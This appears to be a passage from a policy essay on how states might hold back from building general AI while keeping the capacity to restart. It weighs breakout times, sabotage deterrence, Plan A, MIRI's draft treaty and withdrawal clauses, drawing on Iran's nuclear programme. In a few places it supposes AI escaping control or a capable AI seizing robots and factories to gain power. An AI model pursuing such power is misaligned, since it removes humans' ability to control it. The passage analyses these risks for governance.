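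Inspectors now know much less than they did before the attacks. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since June 2025 and has not said what happened to the uranium. They have also never seen a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they had planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day, and they still do not know exactly where the plant is. Iran has told the IAEA that it cannot discuss monitoring while the United States threatens to bomb it again.

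Staying close to a bomb did not protect Iran and probably helped to bring on the attack. Brewer blames weak conventional forces and a nuclear programme that was advanced enough to worry Iran's enemies but still vulnerable to attack. Israel had considered striking the nuclear sites in October 2024, and Brewer thinks it held back mainly because the Biden administration urged restraint. The case therefore seems to count more against edging closer to a bomb during a conflict than against having the means to build one, which Japan has had for decades without being attacked.

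The attacks did not remove the danger either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Better Than Nothing Deals* concludes that air strikes alone cannot eliminate a nuclear programme. The Council's *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy* reports that Israeli policymakers now talk of "mowing the grass", meaning repeated strikes that only delay a programme.

Some Iranians concluded that Iran should have built the bomb. Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei and a former defence minister, said in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s he would support building a bomb, according to INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?*. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute thinks the June 2025 strikes could strengthen people who want a bomb, Iran International reports. But he adds that the strikes could also make continued hedging more attractive, because Iran has seen how exposed it is to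 sabotage and air strikes.

An AI hedger's data centres correspond to Iran's enrichment plants, and its stored weights correspond to the uranium. An attacker could destroy the data centres without finding every copy of the weights, and the attack would probably end any inspections that had been tracking the copies.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists hope that the threat of such attacks could prevent a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, propose a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. They might start with spying and cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and bomb data centres only if those failed. A government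 that expected this would have little reason to try.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already roughly in this position, because data centres are easy to damage. To make it more stable, they suggest that states build data centres far from cities and spell out how they would escalate.

If this worked, a hedger would not need such a short breakout time, because it could use sabotage to slow its rival and gain more time to respond. The hedger might not even need to build general AI, as long as it could keep stopping others from building it.

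AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* has a counterpart called mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country threatens to destroy the other's chips. The agreement itself would make this threat easier to carry out. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten by a contributor to the scenario, each country would know where at least 98.5% of the other's chips were.

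One objection to deterrence by sabotage is that nobody knows what should trigger the sabotage. A country can retaliate for a nuclear attack after seeing that it has happened, but a saboteur has to act beforehand, on a guess about what a training run will produce. AI also improves in many small steps, none of which is clearly a bid for dominance. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, while one that acts on suspicion may attack a harmless project.

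The delay may also be short. In the earlier example, a fleet of 1.7 million chips trained a general AI in 17 days. Destroying 90% of the fleet would extend the training time to 170 days, and the owner could use that time to replace the lost chips and move the surviving ones somewhere safer. Cyberattacks might cause less delay, because a developer can restart a spoiled run from a saved copy. As in Iran, the attacker would probably have to keep attacking.

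Attacking a leading AI power also risks escalation because, unlike Iran, it could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States might doubt that China would bomb a data centre in Texas, and China might doubt that the United States would bomb one on Chinese soil. If neither believes the threat of bombing, only covert sabotage remains, which is less dangerous but easier to survive. The proposal therefore seems more useful for slowing a rival than for stopping a determined one.

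### Whether idle chips would be a target

Governments have often considered attacking nuclear plants before they produced a bomb, so a hedger cannot assume that an idle reserve is safe. A data centre that serves hospitals and banks has some protection, because an attack on it would harm civilians and bring wide condemnation. A building full of idle chips lacks this protection because it has no customers, and its main purpose is to make a breakout faster. Inspectors would also have recorded its location. Schelling noticed the same problem with plans to store warheads under inspection, apart from their missiles, because an enemy would know where to strike.

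He also pointed out that separating the parts of a weapon gives the enemy more ways to disable it. An AI reserve needs chips, fast links, power and cooling. If an attacker had a 10% chance of disabling each, and the loss of any one would stop the restart, the attacker would have about a 34% chance of stopping it. A hedger could lower this chance by keeping spare parts and dividing its chips among several sites, but it would then need more inspectors and find it harder to use all the chips for one model.

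A rival has little reason to hurry while inspectors confirm that a hedger's chips are off. Attacking the chips would end the inspections and probably start the breakout that the rival feared. The temptation to attack would be strongest just after the hedger switched the chips on, when the rival had evidence of a restart and could still interrupt it. A hedger that planned to restart openly would therefore need to protect its data centres throughout training, and shorter training would give an attacker less time to act.

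Reserves on both sides could make this worse. If each side could destroy the other's chips but not protect its own, the side that attacked first would keep the only working reserve. Schelling wrote that the United States needed a couple of decades to make its nuclear forces reasonably safe from a surprise attack. Nobody has done comparable work for data centres.

### The rushed restart

A hedger that escapes attack may still build general AI badly because it is rushing. One cause is overhang. Suppose two countries freeze their models for two years, while each year their chip capacity grows 2.6-fold and their algorithms become three times as efficient. When they restart, they could train a model with about 60 times as much effective compute as the last one. That is similar to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but with no models in between.

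Developers learn from those intermediate models which safety methods stop working as models become more capable, and can fix them before the next step. After a jump, they would be relying on methods tested only on much weaker systems. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest that algorithms might improve little on a fixed amount of compute. If that happened during the freeze, the jump would be smaller, but the extra chips alone would still make it nearly sevenfold.

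The other cause is time pressure. In the faster of the earlier worked examples, breakout took 166 days, including two months for post-training and testing. If the hedger cut those two months to two weeks, its chance of answering a rival in time would rise from 83% to about 91%. A government in a crisis might well do this, since it could see the rival's progress much more clearly than a flaw nobody had tested for, even though rushing would defeat the purpose of the restraint.

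Supporters of restraint reply that it also gives people time to learn how to make AI safe. In Plan A, the two countries would use their best AI to work on this problem during the pause, while keeping that AI in guarded data centres. In Gan's simulations, safety research during a pause also has a large benefit.

The benefit is likely to be smaller for a narrow-only actor. Much safety research consists of experiments on capable general models, and such an actor has either deleted its own or promised not to run them. It could study smaller models, work on theory, and improve security. It might also negotiate an exception to let researchers study stored models under inspection, but rivals would then have to trust that the work was only about safety.

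Whether restraint lowers the danger overall depends on how it is likely to end. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 40% if general AI is built now, 20% if work restarts in an orderly way after years of safety research, and 60% if the restart is rushed. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the chance of a rushed restart is below 50%. If an agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing into a rush each year, the cumulative chance of a rush would reach 50% after about thirteen and a half years. But a rushed restart might be no worse than an ordinary race, in which case restraint would be worthwhile however it ended.

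Arms control agreements tend to end. *Introducing Plan A* names collapse as the biggest risk of going too slowly, and cites New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. A hedger can reduce the danger by planning its restart in advance, for example by deciding which tests a new model must pass, who may waive them, and how large a jump in compute to allow at once. Schelling called for the same kind of preparation before any change in the readiness of nuclear forces, including simulations of what each side could do, how quickly, and what the other would see.

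### Open and secret breakouts

A country that breaks out openly can use all its chips, but its rival will know and can restart too. If it breaks out secretly, it avoids that response but can use only the few chips that inspectors have missed.

AI Futures Project estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that a secret Chinese project would need more than a decade to reach AI that gave China a decisive advantage. In its scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100 equivalents at the start of 2029, while the world has about 200 million, roughly half of them used for AI research and development. The summary puts the hidden share at 1.5% of China's compute, which matches the 500,000 figure if China has about 33 million H100 equivalents.

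Readers of the scenario questioned why a secret project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence when open development was only about a year away from it at the start of the pause. This seemed especially strange because the agreement would make nearly all research public. AI Futures Project replied that progress depends heavily on compute, and that the agreement would favour progress from extra chips over progress from better algorithms, which leaves less for a secret project to copy.

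Gan's square-root rule gives a rough check. With 500,000 chips against 100 million, the secret project has one two-hundredth of the research compute and works about one fourteenth as fast. A year's work with 100 million chips would therefore take it about 14 years, which is close to AI Futures Project's answer. But this assumes that algorithms do not improve. The table shows what happens if they do, assuming that a better algorithm helps as much as an equivalent number of extra chips. The last column assumes that inspectors miss 1.5% of the world's chips instead of 1.5% of China's.

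| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 500,000 hidden chips | 3 million hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.5-fold | 6.7 years | 3.8 years |
| Threefold | 4.0 years | 2.6 years |

The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends on both slow algorithmic progress and good chip records. A new method that needed far less compute would shorten all these times and might let many other groups build general AI, although Gundlach and colleagues' findings make this less likely.

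A faster project also gives others less time to find it. People who know about a secret project may talk, and others may notice where it gets its equipment and power. Schelling thought that a whistle-blower was the only real threat to a government hiding plutonium. If others had a 10% chance of finding the project each year, they would have a 77% chance of finding it within 14 years, but only a 34% chance within four. AI Futures Project expects detection to improve a great deal by 2040. It thinks discovery is likely even without that improvement, but is less sure of this.

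A secret project would be more dangerous under narrow-only restraint than under Plan A. Under Plan A, both countries already have AI at the level of top human experts, so a secret project has to go well beyond that level to gain much. If everyone else has only narrow AI, the project gains an advantage as soon as it reaches general AI.

A hedger with a large reserve could still respond to a secret project. If the project had been running for three years at one fourteenth of full speed, a restart on 100 million chips could match its work in about 11 weeks. If the hedger took three months to decide and assemble the chips, the whole response would take about six months. The hedger would fail to catch up if the project had already built general AI and was using it to speed up its own research. Otherwise, a large reserve protects its owner better against a secret breakout than against an open one,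 in which the rival can also use its whole fleet.

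## Choosing how close to stay to general AI

A large reserve protects a hedger against a rival's secret breakout, but it also lets the hedger break out quickly itself. Each step closer to general AI strengthens the hedge but leaves rivals less warning, which gives them more reason for alarm.

In *Threatening Proliferation* (2018), Tristan Volpe studied this trade-off among states that used their nuclear programmes to bargain with the United States. He describes a 1975 American intelligence assessment of several allies. Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had sought more military support, and Japan had sought the return of Okinawa. Each tried to convince Washington that it would forgo the bomb if it got what it wanted, but might not otherwise.

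In *Leveraging Latency*, Volpe (2023) argues that the more a state threatens to build a bomb, the harder it is for that state to convince others that it will stop once they give in to its demands. In his view, a state enters a "Goldilocks zone" when it first becomes able to make fissile material, because its threat is then believable and it still has to do fairly little to make a promise of restraint believable too. Further progress brings diminishing returns, because the state has to do more to prove its good intentions and because mature nuclear programmes are hard to redirect. Volpe develops the argument with studies of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran.

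He writes about extracting concessions, whereas an AI hedger mostly wants a rival to refrain from something. Both aims require a threat and a promise, so the same trade-off should apply to the hedger. But a bargaining state can trade away its capacity once it has a deal, while a hedger needs a position it can hold for years.

### Whether AI has a middle

Volpe's zone begins at a technical step that takes years and is often visible to outsiders. AI has no obvious equivalent, and if one exists, the leading developers are probably past it. The earlier worked examples suggest that a middle zone can exist for AI, but that it would shift over time.

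In the deterrence example, the rival held back if it expected the hedger to answer within ten months. The hedger needed one month to notice the race, so a breakout time of up to nine months was short enough to deter the rival. Suppose the rival also feels safe only if the hedger would need at least four months to break out. The middle range for breakout time is then four to nine months.

The two sides would use different estimates, however. The hedger has to allow for a month of deciding and two months of post-training and testing, while the rival has to allow for a hedger that has already decided and skips the testing. With 200,000 chips and a training run of 145 days, the hedger's estimate starts at 295 days and the rival's at 205. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the hedger's estimate will fall below nine months about two months from the start, and the rival's will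 fall below four months about nine months from the start. The hedge suits both sides only during the seven or eight months in between.

The hedger could stay in the middle by giving up chips as algorithms improve. To cancel a threefold gain each year, it would have to cut its 200,000 chips to about 7,400 within three years. Few governments would do that willingly, especially if they weren't sure how fast algorithms were improving.

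### Plan A: stopping at the level of top experts

Of the main proposals, Plan A would leave countries closest to superintelligence. It would let developers build general AI up to the level of top human experts, rather than restricting them to narrow AI. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, recommends Plan A rather than predicting it. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

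Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, described its four principles in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026): governments should slow AI research down, make developers publish it, let other companies and countries catch up, and keep the progress reversible. According to *Introducing Plan A*, existing companies would keep training models in data centres that both countries audit. The two governments would jointly raise a cap on capabilities until the mid-2030s and then pause. If by 2040 nobody had learned how to make more capable AI safe, the pause could continue.

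The fourth principle exists because the number of chips would keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that total compute would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times as fast. A leap to superintelligence that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's square-root rule gives longer times, about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040, but governments would struggle to respond even in that time.

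Plan A therefore relies on each country being able to destroy the other's new data centres. The American ones would be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada, and the chips would stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other country. Forethought's main doubt is whether a government would actually destroy the other's data centres. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could join the race and keep its own. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States would soon rebuild.

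China would have a further reason to hesitate, because mutual destruction of the data centres would leave it further behind America. Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. Forethought estimates that mutual destruction would cut China's compute from about half of America's to a tenth. One possible fix is to let AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

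This seems a serious weakness. Plan A gives it more thought than most of its critics do, but it still requires a government to accept an enormous and certain loss to prevent a danger that the government's next leader might not believe in.

### A limit set by breakout time

Negotiators could instead decide how much warning they need and work out from that what they can permit, as the Americans did with Iran. They might permit only AI that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to develop into AI that could carry out AI research unaided or help someone make a biological weapon.

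The long target allows for error. If the estimate is three times too high, an agreement designed for three years still leaves one year, in which slow institutions can do something useful. An agreement designed for one year would leave four months.

Limits on models and limits on chips can substitute for each other. A stronger permitted model with fewer chips might give the same breakout time as a weaker model with more chips. If someone leaked a better training method or published the weights of a stronger model, the parties could restore the breakout time by lowering the cap on chips or deleting their best permitted models.

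Staying two years away from general AI would probably require the parties to delete some of their current models, cut their chips sharply, or do both. In Gan's model, AI that can automate coding comes only about 18 months before AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A two-year limit would therefore rule out AI that can automate coding, and Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code. Deletion can't remove models whose weights have been published, so if the best open models were seven months behind the best closed ones, deleting the closed ones would gain seven months at most.

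In principle this design suits a hedge better than the others, because it sets a limit on breakout time, which is what both sides care about. But inspectors can't measure a breakout time the way they can count chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists among its open questions how long it would take to make chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of capability from different starting points. Until researchers have better answers, each proposal to move the limit could start a dispute between the parties' experts.

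### Caps on training and tracked chips

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, sets its limits in quantities that are easier to check. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The threshold for the ban is a tenth of the one in the Sanders bill, and slightly below the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025.

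Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The two rules complement each other because 16 chips, at the speed assumed in the earlier examples, could complete a run of 10^22 operations in 18 days but would need about five years for 10^24. Small hidden clusters could therefore do little unless their owners linked many of them or found much better algorithms.

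The draft also restricts research, because algorithms could improve. Inspectors would look for forbidden work through interviews and whistle-blowers, among other methods. The research restriction is probably the hardest part to enforce, because pursuing a promising idea takes far less equipment than a training run.

The draft forbids a great deal but could still leave a short breakout time. People could keep using current AI, and the chips would still exist. A government that expelled the inspectors and took over 200,000 monitored chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in three and a half hours. If general AI took 10^27, breakout would take the same five to ten months as before, and current models could help with the research from the first day. MIRI also proposes that the parties disrupt dangerous projects if necessary, so the government might be interrupted before it finished.

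MIRI's research agenda suggests that governments prepare for such a halt before anyone decides on one. They would build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. This reverses the usual hedge, because a government with an Off Switch continues to build AI while keeping the ability to stop. The switch would also be useful to people who doubt that a halt is necessary now.

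### Dismantling the chip supply chain

A reader commenting on *AI 2040* asked why governments willing to accept Plan A would not go further. The reader suggested they could destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines those factories depend on, then disperse the teams that know how to build the machines. The reader guessed that rebuilding the supply chain and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years.

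One advantage is that governments are better at controlling factories than ideas. A chip factory is much easier to find than an important advance in a research paper. For example, an American regulator with 200 employees might have to decide whether an Indian company's paper on training data hid such an advance, while the companies it regulates were already copying the method.

The proposal leaves countries almost no fallback. A country that discovered a secret project could attack it, but could not respond by building general AI itself. Waiting would also achieve less if people did not use the time well. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would keep very capable AI running to work on safety, whereas this proposal relies on the world becoming wiser or friendlier in the meantime. The reader hoped that in a century the great powers might get on as well as France and Germany do now.

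Nate Soares of MIRI favours a full shutdown for a different reason. He expects people who use AI to help with safety work to settle on wrong answers, according to comments quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He still thinks Plan A could help if it produced evidence that convinced world leaders to shut everything down.

| Design | What the parties keep | What they give up | Likely breakout time | Main weakness |
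|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Growing fleets and expert-level AI | Secret research; superintelligence for now | Weeks by 2033, days or less by 2040 | Governments may not destroy the data centres |
| Limit set by breakout time | Models and chips below a moving limit | Probably some current models | Two to three years, if the estimate is right | Nobody can measure it |
| MIRI's draft | Current AI and monitored chips | Large training runs and much AI research | Perhaps five to ten months | Research is hard to police |
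| Dismantling | Published knowledge and some old chips | Chip factories and most chips | 10 to 20 years | No answer to a secret project except force |

### Why a deeper halt makes a secret project worth more

A contributor to Plan A replied to the reader that a secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a great deal if the rest of the world had dismantled its chips. In that case, by 2040 the project could have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and come close to automating AI research, while talks about restarting AI dragged on for years.

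The reader gave several reasons to worry less. Governments afraid enough of AI to destroy their own chip industries would probably not want a secret project. If a government started one anyway, the reader thought that spies would have a better than 70% chance of finding it, and that other governments would then bomb it. Most chips also fail after about five years of use. If they fail at random and last five years on average, only about 14,000 of the 100,000 would still work after ten years. Even a very capable AI would also need robots and factories to gain power, and these would be conspicuous in a world that had none, whereas under Plan A it might take over existing ones.

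Another commenter objected to the first of these reasons, arguing that governments that feared AI more would agree on a lower limit, but each could still gain an advantage by slightly exceeding it. That seems right for small violations, though fear should still discourage a government from going all the way to superintelligence.

The two sides are partly talking about different effects of a deeper halt. Such a halt makes a secret project slower and less likely to succeed, because the project has nobody to copy and cannot replace its chips, but it also makes success more valuable. If the chance of success fell by half and the advantage grew tenfold, the expected gain from cheating would be five times as large. Nobody knows which effect is larger. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain very uncertain.

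For narrow-only restraint, the paradox is an argument for keeping at least enough of a reserve to overtake a project that has to hide.

### Matched capacity and capped growth

If two countries could restart equally quickly, neither would gain much by going first, as Schell argued. Plan A moves towards this balance by publishing algorithms and letting China nearly catch up in compute. Forethought objects that if the deal then collapsed, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. In Gan's model, the agreement is also shorter when the two sides are equally strong. The leading country would be giving up its lead to secure its rival's cooperation, and might reasonably question whether it gets enough in return.

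The time needed to restart has to be the same for each side. An agreement that counted only chips would not account for the advantage of a country that had stored a general model.

A cap on chips would at least stop breakout times from shrinking so quickly. Forethought therefore suggests reversing Plan A's approach by freezing hardware first and letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could add chips later if this turned out to be a mistake, whereas if they added chips first, they would have to destroy valuable data centres to change course.

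Forethought acknowledges two drawbacks of capping chips. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than smaller ones that reason in numbers no human can follow, and better software can leak to secret projects. The first drawback hardly applies to actors that train only narrow models. The second does apply, but *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that a version of the plan built around limits on compute would be easier to enforce. For a hedge, the case for capping chips looks stronger than the case against it.

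### A date for restarting

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at how past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment provided for their own termination. None specified conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. They mainly covered what happens when one state wants to leave.

For AI, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the limits for two more years or end them. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also left the details until later, but unlike the AI agreement, it imposed no binding limits in the meantime.

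A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expected the limits to end would buy chips and hire staff in the last year. This would look very much like preparation for a breakout. A hedger could save money by timing its purchases this way, but it would make its rivals most nervous just before the talks on renewal.

Conditions avoid this problem if the parties can agree on who decides whether the conditions have been met. A critique of Plan A, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the plan has no actual decision procedures. If both governments must agree to raise the ceiling, each has a veto, so a country content with the pause could prolong it indefinitely.

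A shorter term also gives the agreement less time to fail. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites Plan A's own estimate of about a 48% chance that its agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, the chance over Finke's five-year term would be about 28%.

### Notice of withdrawal

Finke also recommends letting a party leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that was far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one will take 12. A party that gave notice as soon as construction began would therefore be free of the limits by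 the time the outsider could begin training.

Four months is a fairly short notice period. In a sample of 86 international agreements, about 28% of the notice periods were four months or shorter. If no outsider could realistically build leading AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because states have disagreed so bitterly about the use of such clauses. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, changed its mind before the notice ran out, and left in 2003. Many states still do not accept that it left legally.

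A notice period reassures rivals because it gives them more warning, but it delays the hedger's answer by the same amount. Its effect depends heavily on what the leaving party is allowed to do in the meantime. In the faster of the earlier examples, the hedger had an 83% chance of answering a race in time. If it had to wait four months before doing anything, its chance would fall to about 64%, just low enough for the rival to race. If it could spend two of those months assembling its chips and staff, its chance would be 74% and the rival would still hold back.

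An agreement could therefore let a departing party prepare to train general AI during the notice period but not start training. It could also waive the notice if inspectors confirmed a serious breach, since a country that had caught its rival cheating probably wouldn't wait four months anyway.

### What one actor can do alone

An actor without an agreement can cap its own chips, base its limit on breakout time, delete its models and publish conditions for restarting. It cannot make a rival match its capacity, put the rival's chips under joint control or dismantle factories abroad. Some measures that help under an agreement backfire without one. Publishing research would let a rival catch up sooner, and deleting models would lengthen only the actor's own breakout time.

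Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. One measure he favours would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and at most 20% for research. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025. By Gan's square-root rule, cutting that share to 20% would slow its research to 63% of its former pace. The measure would slow research rather than restrict companies to narrow AI, but it would be easy to reverse and would keep chips and staff in use.

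A complete American halt would be riskier. MIRI's draft estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, half the time AI Futures Project estimates. With that little time, a country hedging alone could hardly risk promising four months' notice to a rival that had promised nothing. It might do better to announce what would make it restart, such as a rival's model that can do most AI research without people, and to be ready to begin the next day.
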